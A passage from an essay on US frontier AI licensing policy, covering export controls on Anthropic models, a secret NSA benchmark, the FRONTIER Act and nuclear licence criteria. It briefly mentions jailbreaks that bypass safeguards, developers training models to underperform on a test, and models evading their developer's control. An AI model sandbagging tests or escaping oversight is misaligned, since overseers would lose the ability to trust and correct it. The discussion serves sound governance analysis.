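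OpenAI's case is a clearer example of a de facto licence than Anthropic's, because OpenAI faced only a request and still waited twelve days for an answer. Anthropic faced a formal licence requirement under an export statute, even if the department overextended that statute to cover the company.

The order's 60-day period ended on 1 August. An official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), and White House staff briefed invited companies on it the next day. They did not plan to publish the framework, although it is unclassified, unlike the benchmark. An official told The Next Web that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

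The public knows about the framework from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review of up to 30 days, developers would store the model in a high-security environment and limit their employees' access to it. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

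The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a one-page voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets the accord as a turn towards lighter regulation, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor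 by a given date, whereas the June decisions could not be checked in this way. But these milestones concern how companies supervise themselves, and meeting them would not entitle a developer to release a model.

### What a developer could have known

| | Controls on Fable and Mythos | GPT-5.6 preview | Executive order and framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criterion | None | None | None: secret benchmark, unpublished framework |
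| Named decision-maker | Commerce Secretary | None in public | NSA director for coverage; several offices for the review |
| Deadline for a decision | None; 18 days in practice | None; 12 days in practice | Access period of up to 30 days |
| Reasons | Legal grounds and a general risk | None in public | Assessments shared "as appropriate" |
| Appeal | None in the letters | No formal order to appeal against | No enforceable rights |
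| Condition for lifting | None in advance; three commitments afterwards | None | No known test |

Besides having no published criterion to go by, Anthropic could have been misled by the government's existing guidance. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and all three were still on its website. A lawyer who read them on 9 June would probably have told Anthropic that it could offer Fable to foreign customers without a licence. The department's power to send such letters was public, so the company could have known that some intervention was possible, but it could hardly have expected one on this scale.

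Anthropic knew from the letter exactly what it must not do, but not what would get the restriction lifted. It spent the next two weeks working with officials to find out what would satisfy them. Just Security recommended that the department publish the steps needed to remove the threat, though even a private list would have helped the company. Under the three commitments that resulted, Anthropic still cannot tell how many undetected risks, or how slow a report, would count as a breach.

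The 30-day limit applies only to the government's access to the model, although it looks like the strongest protection in the table. Under the published order, silence does not count as consent, and a developer that released on day 31 over officials' objections might receive a letter like the one Anthropic received.

Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable, did. On 23 June, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion had few other arguments available because the Act exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary judicial review for arbitrariness that a refused licence applicant could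 usually seek. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the complaint, which probably left the judge with little to decide.

### The critics' case

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together created a licensing regime, though no single one did. It says the government decided when two leading developers could release their models, and that OpenAI's cooperation was not really voluntary because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

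The timing supports this, since OpenAI agreed to the limited preview two weeks after the export controls, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI acted out of fear. Reddy (2026) describes other incentives in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Early access for trusted partners makes participation commercially valuable, and developers may cooperate to head off stricter regulation. Reddy also points out that when the benchmark is classified, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. These incentives would all push a developer to seek approval even without a threat.

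The think tank's larger worry is abuse. Under secret rules, it says, a president could name one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back a model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But without knowing the criteria, nobody outside the government could tell a legitimate restriction from a corrupt one. The think tank wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

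Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group that favours binding rules, claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes published federal standards, backed by emergency orders that would lapse unless the government went to court. The phrase "unspecified criteria" is fair, but "regularly" is a strong word for two publicly known episodes, one of which removed models already on the market.

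Critics on the right make much the same complaint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration did (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). By September, a coalition from left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Although Thierer wants less regulation and ARI wants more, both need to see the rules before they can debate how strict they should be.

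Smaller developers have a more practical complaint. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and that some makers of open models fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others think the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up by leaving them fewer obstacles. Without the text, even firms working with open weights are unsure whether they may submit a model.

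### The government's case

The administration's main defence is that the system is voluntary. Trump's order refers to "working collaboratively with the private sector", and section 3 lets a developer decline to take part. This is a good defence of the order, but it does not cover the June letter, which threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick weakened it further when he announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", since a company does not need approval for something it is free to do.

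Urgency is a better defence of the June letter. In the order, Trump wrote that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" and promised to confront threats rapidly. Anthropic says Mythos can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. If officials believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards on a model available to the whole world, they could reasonably have acted before writing criteria, since they could lift a mistaken suspension within weeks but could not undo a cyberattack on a hospital. Urgency can excuse the missing explanation on 12 June, and perhaps for some days after. But by 30 June officials had examined the evidence and negotiated terms, and they could have published a summary without delaying anything.

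The remaining defence is that publishing a test for cyber weapons could be dangerous. The order classifies the benchmark without explaining why, but some reasons are fairly obvious. Tasks that measure whether a model can break into real systems may describe ways to break in. A list of those tasks could also show foreign intelligence services which weaknesses worry the NSA. Developers who saw the tasks could train a model to do badly on them without losing the underlying skill.

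These reasons strongly support hiding the questions, but they give less support to hiding the threshold and almost none to hiding the framework, which officials did not classify. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the framework was expected to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and the handling of models during review. If a few passages are sensitive, the White House could remove them and publish the rest.

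### Could a secret benchmark be foreseeable?

The government could keep the benchmark secret but disclose that it exists, publish the procedure for applying it, and tell each applicant its own result. Heron's maker would then know who decides, how long the decision takes, and whether Heron is covered. That would be a large improvement on the situation in June 2026, but whether it would be enough depends mainly on when applicants get their results and what those results contain.

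A result that arrives after training comes too late to guide the developer's investment. The order partly remedies this by letting developers ask about models still under development. If the NSA tested an early version of Heron and warned that it was approaching the threshold, its maker could change its plans. The warning would be somewhat like a tax authority's advance ruling on a planned transaction. However, Axios reports that in August officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Late testing lets the government assess the finished product more accurately, but it removes the early warning that developers most need when the benchmark is secret.

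The NSA would also have to tell a company more than that its model is "covered". If it told Heron's maker that the model scored 71 against a limit of 60, mostly because the model could write working exploits without help, the company would know what to change and roughly how much the score had to fall. After several models, it might know enough to predict the next decision.

Disclosure to each applicant favours companies that have applied before, because a newcomer would have none of their experience. Smaller developers already make this complaint about the August briefing. Applicants also cannot check that officials treated them the same way as their competitors. The European judges who objected to unpublished rules on prisoners' letters would probably not have accepted those rules just because each prisoner saw his own result.

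Publishing a description of the benchmark would help newcomers more. Anthropic has drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks (techniques that bypass a model's safeguards) with four criteria: how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. An official could publish a similar scale for models, with worked examples, without revealing a usable exploit. The draft is only a rough guide, and Anthropic would itself be subject to the resulting rules. Mayer Brown suggests a more formal option, in which the Commerce Department would publish a control listing the technical parameters that concern it.

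To deal with unequal treatment, the government could deposit a dated copy of the benchmark with a court before testing began. A judge with a security clearance could then compare two applicants' results and see whether officials had applied the same limit to both.

A secret benchmark could be foreseeable enough to decide which models the government examines if it comes with early testing, a detailed result, a public description and a judge who can inspect the rest. The case for accepting it is stronger while examination remains truly voluntary, because a developer loses little by guessing wrong, and much weaker if a covered model cannot reach the public until officials are satisfied. The government would then also need a compliance criterion, and the danger of revealing exploits does not justify hiding what a developer must do to get its model released.

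## Kinds of measurable condition, with nuclear licensing as a worked example

A published criterion lets a developer plan, but it protects the public only if it measures something connected to safety. An authority could measure what goes into a model (inputs), what the company does (procedures), what the model can do (capabilities), how well its protections work (safeguards) or how much harm results (outcomes). Here is one example clause of each kind for Heron, the imaginary model awaiting a licence.

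| Kind | Example clause | Who could verify it | How closely it tracks safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | "The licensee shall use no more than 5 × 10^26 operations to train Heron, including operations used to generate training data." | Data centre operators, from usage records | Loosely, since capability depends on much besides compute |
| Procedure | "Before release, the licensee shall publish a safety framework and obtain a completed audit report." | Anyone who can look up the documents | Very loosely, since a poor framework would satisfy it |
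| Capability | "With its safeguards removed, Heron shall complete no more than 5 of the 50 tasks in the authority's cyberattack test." | A government laboratory or an IVO with full access to the model | Fairly closely for the danger tested, if the test is sound |
| Safeguard | "The attack techniques on the authority's list shall defeat Heron's safeguards in no more than 1% of attempts." | Testers hired to attack the model | Fairly closely for known kinds of misuse |
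| Outcome | "The probability that Heron causes more than $500 million of damage in a year shall be below 1 in 100,000." | Nobody directly, only experts making estimates | Directly, if the estimate is right |

### How much each measurement reveals

People can disagree about what counts toward a compute limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include the compute used to produce synthetic training data, a run that crashed and restarted from an earlier point, or an experimental technique that didn't work. Training compute can also be a poor measure of capability. They give the example of o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics although it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. Models of this type also do better on many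 tasks when given more time to think, which uses no extra training compute. Heron could therefore become more capable after the authority had licensed it and still stay under its limit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather choose which companies to regulate by their annual spending on AI research or compute. Spending may well be a better coverage threshold, since accountants already audit it, but it would be a poor compliance criterion because a company's budget doesn't show whether a particular model is safe to release.

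If a law did limit compute, outsiders could check some of the developer's figures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that auditors receive detailed but anonymized usage reports from the largest data centres. It also describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor can run this check without seeing the computation itself.

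Procedures are much easier to verify. A clerk could confirm in five minutes that Heron's maker had published a framework and that an auditor had signed a report, even if the framework was useless and the report listed forty serious faults. The drafter could require a report with no unresolved serious faults, but somebody would then have to judge what counts as serious.

Capability tests measure the danger more directly. If Heron can't write a working exploit even without its safeguards, it won't be much help to a hacker who gets around them. But a low score can also mean that the testers did a poor job, and making AI tests reliable is a large problem in itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about which properties of a model would be dangerous and how to measure them.

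Safeguard criteria matter most for a model that has failed the capability test, because its safety then depends on keeping the capability away from people who would misuse it. The filter that Anthropic trained in June 2026 would have met the 1% clause for the one technique Amazon had found, but that is little evidence of how it would perform against a technique nobody has tried yet.

The other main safeguard is protecting the model weights from theft. Belfield cites the research organization RAND, which defines five security levels, from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 could probably stop cybercrime groups and disloyal employees, while SL5 is meant to withstand the most capable states. He wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached SL3. Since the levels describe which attackers a company could resist, an inspector can't measure them directly and would have to check a list of controls,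 then hire people to try to break in.

The public cares about outcomes. The $500 million in Heron's clause comes from S.B. 1047, the vetoed California bill, which used that figure alongside mass casualties to define the harms it was meant to prevent. An authority can count such harms after a release, but it has to decide on a licence beforehand, and nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate their frequency. Three competent experts might put Heron's risk at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. The outcome clause therefore isn't measurable, even though it contains two precise numbers. A test that also weighed the harm against the model's benefits, as the FRONTIER Act would, would need even more judgement.

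Procedures are the easiest conditions to verify but the least informative about risk, and outcomes are the reverse. Capabilities and safeguards fall somewhere in between. Compute is an exception to this trade-off because it is harder to measure than it looks and is only loosely related to risk.

### Results or management

Scholars of regulation call a rule performance-based if it sets a result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. Heron's capability, safeguard and outcome clauses are all performance-based. Management-based regulation instead requires a company to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow the plan. The published safety frameworks in California and New York are mild examples of management-based regulation.

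The legal scholar Cary Coglianese favours the management-based approach for AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that guardrails suit roads because they are fixed barriers, but that it is unrealistic to seek an equivalent for AI. They prefer a "leash", which gives a company room to move under supervision. Their main reason, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), is that AI is too varied for prescriptive rules.

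This is a strong argument against writing one rule for every chatbot, medical scanner and self-driving car. It is weaker against frontier licensing, which would cover perhaps five to ten American companies making rather similar products. It still applies in part, because a single general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and a limit on cyberattack scores does nothing about biological weapons.

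Performance-based rules may also lead companies to aim at the test instead of the result. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emissions limits in the laboratory because their software detected when a test was under way. Management-based rules avoid the fixed target, but they leave the regulator checking whether a company has a plan and followed it, which matters less than whether the plan was any good.

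A licensing statute could combine the two. The company would study its own risks and propose tests, and the authority would revise the tests and write them into the licence as fixed criteria. American nuclear regulators already do something close to this.

### Criteria written into a nuclear licence

Under the older US procedure for licensing reactors, a company first got a construction permit and then, once it had built the plant, an operating licence. The company could therefore spend billions of dollars on a reactor without knowing whether it would be allowed to operate the plant. In 1992, Congress added a combined licence that covers both construction and operation.

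The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must list in each combined licence the inspections, tests and analyses that the company will perform, along with the acceptance criteria, a package known in the industry as ITAAC. Section 185(b) of the Atomic Energy Act requires the criteria to be "necessary and sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the company has built the plant, and will operate it, in line with its licence and the law. Requiring sufficient criteria protects the company, because a plant that meets them all has done everything this stage requires. The word "necessary" is meant to keep out tests that add nothing.

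The NRC's detailed rules are in Part 52 of its regulations, which eCFR, the government's online edition, sets out. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The applicant proposes the criteria, and the NRC puts the final list in the licence. After that, the NRC can change the list only through limited procedures.
2. The company builds at its own risk. Each time it meets a criterion, it sends the NRC a closure notice with enough information to demonstrate this.
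3. If new information undermines a closed criterion, the company must notify the NRC again and show that the plant still complies.
4. If any criteria remain open 225 days before the company plans to load nuclear fuel, it must explain how it will meet each of them.
5. At least 180 days before the planned loading, the NRC announces that the plant intends to operate. People whom the plant might affect then have 60 days to request a hearing. They must make an initial showing that the plant fails a criterion, or will fail it, and that the failure would leave the public without adequate protection.
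6. The company reports that it has met all the criteria. It may not operate the reactor, or load fuel to begin doing so, until the NRC finds that this is true.
7. The criteria then expire, apart from any still subject to a hearing, and the licence's operating rules take effect.

The ITAAC therefore fully qualify as completion conditions. They also give the public a specific basis for objecting, which nobody had during the release decisions of June 2026.

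### How one criterion closes

The NRC licensed two new reactors, Units 3 and 4, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. One of their ITAAC concerned the coatings inside the containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. The criterion required a dry film density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot.

To close a criterion like this, the company had to do the specified work and describe its method and results in a notice. According to NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document, Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3*, officials then checked that the notice quoted the criterion exactly as it appeared in the licence, that the method was sound and repeatable, that inspectors had finished their planned inspections and had no unresolved findings, and that a company representative had signed. They rejected notices that merely asserted that the plant had passed. A notice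 had to make the company's reasoning clear to a "reasonable person", which official guidance defined as someone familiar with nuclear rules and engineering. Officials therefore still had to judge whether the evidence was clear enough, but not what the plant had to achieve.

The officials who reviewed the notices did not repeat the tests. Inspectors checked about 37% of Unit 3's criteria, which they chose according to how much each inspection was likely to reveal.

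One batch of the coating had a density of 99.88 pounds per cubic foot, 0.12% below the limit. According to NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024), the company had to analyse the batch and write a report justifying its use, which NRC staff then had to review. The *Lessons-Learned Report* says a tolerance around the limit could have saved this effort. A tolerance would help when a measurement is slightly uncertain, but sooner or later a batch will fall just outside the tolerance too.

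### What happened at Vogtle

The NRC issued the combined licences for both reactors on 10 February 2012. Unit 3's licence originally contained 875 ITAAC. Of these, 819 came from the AP1000, a reactor design the NRC had already certified, and 56 were specific to the site. By July 2022, amendments that merged some criteria and removed duplicates had cut the total to 398. Merging reduced the paperwork but also created some very large criteria that stayed open until near the end of construction, even though the company had finished parts of them years before.

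The company, Southern Nuclear, reported on 29 July 2022 that Unit 3 had met all its criteria, and the NRC made its finding on 3 August. For Unit 4 the dates were 20 and 28 July 2023. According to the NRC's *Vogtle Unit 4 Combined License*, Southern Nuclear had reported one of Unit 4's criteria complete in August 2014, almost nine years before the finding. That gap shows why the rules require a new notice if something changes after a criterion has closed.

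Inspectors made 121 findings at Unit 3 and rated all but two at the lowest level of significance. The two more serious ones concerned electrical cables. In some cabinets, for example, the company had not kept safety cables the required inch away from other cables. NRC (2021) told the company to resolve the separation problems before the final finding, but saw no immediate danger because the reactor had no fuel in it. An AI authority would also want to find faults before a system can hurt anyone.

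Several disputes arose from the wording of the criteria:

- One test specified nitrogen, but the plant's nitrogen system wasn't ready. Compressed air would have worked just as well, yet the company had to apply for a licence amendment and an exemption before it could use it.
- Some tests had to take place under "pre-operational" pressure, temperature and flow, which neither the licence nor the safety report defined.
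- Southern Nuclear thought one criterion required it only to look at the barriers that kept intruders out. The NRC had meant it to check that they worked.
- Another criterion required an inspection of certain temperature sensor cables after installation. Workers could install the sensors only after loading the fuel, and the company could load the fuel only after meeting the criterion. The NRC eventually removed the requirement.

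The sensor criterion was clear and public but impossible to obey, so it would have failed Lon Fuller's test of practicability. It stayed in a licence written by specialists for more than nine years. People who draft AI criteria in a hurry should expect to make worse mistakes, and will need a quick way to correct them. The NRC's usual process for revising guidance took two years, which its own staff considered too slow for a construction project and which is longer than the working life of many frontier models.

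The Vogtle expansion ran years late and billions of dollars over budget, according to the trade publication Industrial Info Resources. The NRC concluded that its regulation had caused no unnecessary delay, and pointed out that only about a week passed between each company notice and the final finding. But the NRC was assessing its own work, and that week covers only the last stage, so it would not include any time lost earlier over nitrogen or undefined terms. The project's troubles also had other causes, including the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, which led to a change of contractors.

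The criteria seem to have done what Congress mainly wanted, since neither finished reactor stood idle while officials decided whether it was safe enough. They did not make construction cheap or fast. Another company with the same kind of licence stopped building two reactors at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina in 2017.

The NRC has since proposed relying less on fixed numbers in some places and more in others. In July 2026, it proposed letting applicants suggest alternatives to fixed limits on things such as temperature, pressure and dose, because many of those limits reflect what engineers knew when they wrote them. On the same day, it proposed replacing the qualitative standard that radiation exposure be "as low as is reasonably achievable" with a system that relies on explicit dose limits. Officials complained that the qualitative standard had led to open-ended and subjective expectations,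 according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The two proposals are consistent, because a numerical limit is useful when people understand what it measures and can revise it as their understanding improves. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gave December as the expected date for the final licensing rule.

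### Why the method works for reactors

The NRC largely settled whether an AP1000 is safe when it certified the design and issued the licences, using expert judgement and the broad standard of "reasonable assurance". The ITAAC at Vogtle then checked whether the company had built the reactor that the NRC had approved. They did not, by themselves, measure the reactor's safety. About 94% of Unit 3's original criteria came from the certified design, and most of them would also apply to the next AP1000.

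Engineers also understand the physics of reactors. A valve that opens at a given pressure during a test will probably open at that pressure during an emergency, and it cannot detect whether it is being tested. Decades of reactor operation have shown how pumps, pipes and cables fail, so engineers can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to be damaged and decide which parts need the most attention.

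Repetition may have helped too. At Unit 3, inspectors spent 29% more hours on ITAAC than the NRC had estimated, while at Unit 4 they spent 32% fewer. Some of the saving, though, may come from the NRC's 2020 decision to cut duplicate inspections.

Checking that an AI model matches an approved one would be easier than doing the same for a reactor. The authority could record a digital fingerprint of Heron's weights and confirm in minutes that the company was running the same file. The fingerprint would not cover the tools and software around the model, which also affect what it can do, but the authority could specify those as well.

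AI lacks the earlier step. Nobody has a certified design for a safe frontier model, and Heron's developers have no blueprint that an engineer could study in advance. As Belfield points out, they choose data and training methods, and often discover what the model can do only after training it. The authority could correctly confirm that the company had released the version of Heron that the authority had examined, and still be wrong about whether that version was safe.

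### Which AI duties could be written this way

Some duties concern the company's computers and staff more than the model's behaviour. An authority could write criteria for these now, in the form the NRC uses. The figures below are illustrations, and a real authority would have to justify them.

| Duty | Commitment | Test | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Nobody can remove Heron's weights without authorization | Hired attackers, starting with an ordinary employee's access, spend 30 days trying to steal a dummy file | The file never leaves the network, and the company detects every attempt within an hour |
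| Shutdown | The company can stop every copy of Heron that it runs | An inspector orders a shutdown without warning | Every copy stops within 15 minutes, and none restarts without authorization |
| Incident reporting | The company reports serious incidents promptly | An inspector stages ten incidents that meet the legal definition | The authority receives a complete report on each within 72 hours |

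Weight security is probably the best candidate. Computer security has its own long history of failures to learn from, although thieves, unlike corrosion, adapt to defences. The company would therefore need to reopen a closed criterion if, say, someone found a flaw in the software guarding the weights.

The shutdown test is simple to run and would show whether the company knew where all its copies of the model were. It would not show that anyone could stop a stolen copy, or a model whose weights were already public. The reporting drill similarly measures how quickly the company reports the incidents it notices but reveals less about those the company misses, so a company could pass easily and still overlook a subtle incident.

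All three duties continue after release, whereas ITAAC expire once the reactor is ready to operate. An AI licence could copy the nuclear solution, in which operating rules replace the construction criteria. Heron's maker would have to pass the three tests before release and repeat them every year, and it could lose its licence if it failed.

Other duties can't yet take this form. "Heron will not give an amateur meaningful help in making a biological weapon" and "Heron will not deceive its operators" are sensible commitments, and testers can look for violations. An authority could also set a maximum score for a capability test or a maximum success rate for attacks. But these tests would not be "sufficient" in the nuclear statute's sense, because nobody can currently write a list of tests that would give reasonable assurance that a model passing them all is safe.

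Congress could still require the authority to refuse a licence if Heron failed any listed test. If Heron passed them all, the authority could refuse only if it identified a specific danger and gave written reasons, and its decision would be open to appeal. Heron's maker would have less certainty than Southern Nuclear had. But if Congress copied "necessary and sufficient" into an AI statute today, the authority would have to license a model that passed every listed test, even if its engineers had just discovered a danger the tests didn't cover.

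## Acceptable risk as a legal test

Congress could avoid that trap with a broad standard. It would name the result it wants and leave experts to judge whether each model achieves it, instead of listing the tests a model must pass. The leading American example is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Under the bill, licensed private assessors would judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

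Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its deadlines and penalties fit that description, but its central test is a standard rather than a rule. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the test the "benchmark" for assessments, although AI engineers normally use that word for a fixed set of tasks that produces a score.

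In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By December Trahan was reworking it and might advance it without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build their successors, so the test described here may well remain in the bill.

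### What counts as a catastrophe

A risk is catastrophic under the bill if it is foreseeable and material, and if the model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give help that is not publicly available with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
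- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal activity, as well as information already available in similar form from sources other than this type of AI model. It also excludes many harms that add up slowly. If a hundred thieves each used Heron to steal $20 million, they would take $2 billion in total, but no single incident would reach the threshold.

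The two numbers describe the size of the harm. The only standard for its likelihood is "foreseeable and material", so two experts who agree on what a disaster would look like could still disagree on whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of it meets that standard.

### Two assessors, one model

In a hypothetical example, two assessors, Alder and Birch, examine Heron. Both expect it to produce $50 billion of benefits. Both think the catastrophe to worry about is a cyberattack that disables much of the power grid, at a cost of $10 trillion. They disagree only about how likely the attack is.

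| Assessor | Probability of catastrophe | Expected harm (probability × loss) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.1% | $10 billion | Benefits outweigh risk, so Alder approves |
| Birch | 2% | $200 billion | Risk outweighs benefits, so Birch refuses |

The two sides are equal at a probability of 0.5%, or 1 in 200. Birch would therefore approve Heron only if better safeguards reduced the estimated probability by more than three quarters.

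The bill contains no method for estimating the probability or combining two estimates, so it doesn't settle which assessor is right. Averaging the estimates gives a probability of 1.05% and an expected harm of $105 billion, so Heron fails. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates multiplied together) when estimates differ by a large factor. That gives about 0.45% and $45 billion, so Heron passes.

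Experience would not settle the disagreement quickly either. Suppose an observer thinks Alder and Birch are equally likely to be right, then sees ten models with Heron's level of risk cause no catastrophe. The observer should still give Birch about a 45% chance of being right, because even if Birch is right, the most likely outcome was no catastrophe in ten releases.

Even if the assessors agreed on the probability, they could still disagree about the result. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives does not define "benefits", so an assessor could count only what Heron adds. If older models could already provide $45 billion of Heron's $50 billion, Heron adds only $5 billion, and even Alder would have to refuse it. The bill also has no method for comparing deaths with dollars. Its thresholds put 50 deaths or serious injuries alongside $1 billion of damage, which would imply $20 million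 each, but Congress probably wouldn't mean this as a price. The bill requires assessors to consider probability and magnitude but not to multiply them, so Alder might refuse Heron at 0.1% because it thinks no benefit justifies risking a loss that large.

Two features of the test favour approval. It counts only catastrophic risks against a model, which excludes ordinary fraud and lost privacy, but it appears to count all of the model's benefits. It also permits more danger as a model becomes more valuable. If Heron's benefits were $500 billion, an assessor using expected values could accept almost a 5% chance of the $10 trillion loss.

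Drug regulators make a similar trade when they accept harsher side effects in a cancer drug than in a headache pill. But trials show them how often the side effects occur, and the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit. A power grid failure would hurt millions of people who had never used Heron.

### How the assessors get and lose their licences

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each developer with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire an IVO.

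An applicant for an IVO licence submits a plan that sets out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, how it will update them, and how it will prescribe corrections. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. Alder could propose testing Heron on a replica of a power company's network, Birch could propose asking a panel of experts for probabilities, and the Under Secretary could approve both plans.

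The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or if it lost its independence. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified fall short of the standard, unless the IVO spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

The Under Secretary must also revoke an IVO's licence if technology has made its methods obsolete. An IVO that kept using an outdated test could therefore lose its business, whereas a test written into a statute would stay there until Congress amended it. But the Under Secretary would need enough expertise to notice that an IVO's test was outdated. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the office's other duties, including setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks,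 defining when a model has changed substantially and receiving incident reports.

### What follows an adverse assessment

Suppose Heron's maker has hired Birch. Birch must report at least every six months, and its assessment covers both the models the company releases and those it uses only internally. When Birch finds that Heron falls short, it sends its report and recommended corrections to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company then has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, and Birch has seven days to state whether that is adequate. Within 30 days of getting the report, the company must send the Under Secretary its response, including Birch's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the company misses these steps, it risks a fine of up to $1 million a day.

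Release does not automatically become unlawful if Birch's opinion is still negative. The bill leaves the circumstances "mandating corrective action" to later regulations, so the Under Secretary might add a stronger consequence. If Birch decides that Heron poses an imminent catastrophic risk, Birch must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who can issue an emergency order. But a model's risks could outweigh its benefits without coming close to that emergency threshold.

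ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that companies with a strong incentive to release risky models would do the cost-benefit analysis and make the initial decision. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model and supports the bill, also wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Congress should probably fill this gap in the bill, since both the bill's critics and the main advocate of its central idea point to it.

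Congress could turn the scheme into a licensing regime by forbidding release until an IVO gave a favourable opinion. That would close the gap, but Heron's release would then depend on whether its maker had hired Alder or Birch.

### When a rule is worth writing

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an influential paper by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, argues that rules cost more to write because somebody has to do the research in advance. Standards cost more to use, because people must pay advisers to predict how a standard will apply and adjudicators must work out the answer in each case. Rules therefore tend to be cheaper when the same situation comes up often, and standards when it is rare or varies a lot.

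Suppose a good test for frontier models costs $20 million more to write than a one-line standard, and saves $500,000 in expert and legal fees per decision. It would pay for itself after 40 decisions. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts roughly five frontier labs in the United States. If each submitted two models a year, the test would have to stay useful for four years. That is a long time for an AI test, so on these made-up figures the standard is cheaper. A rule would do better for duties that hardly change from one model to the next, such as protecting the weights from theft.

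These sums leave out the cost of mistakes. If a wrong decision could cost $10 trillion, $20 million is trivial, and Congress should care much more about which kind of law leads to fewer bad releases. Kaplow's framework accounts for this, because in it people who can cheaply find out what the law requires are more likely to comply. Under either approach, someone will also have to investigate how dangerous Heron is. With a standard, that investigation may happen in the weeks before release, when the company is impatient.

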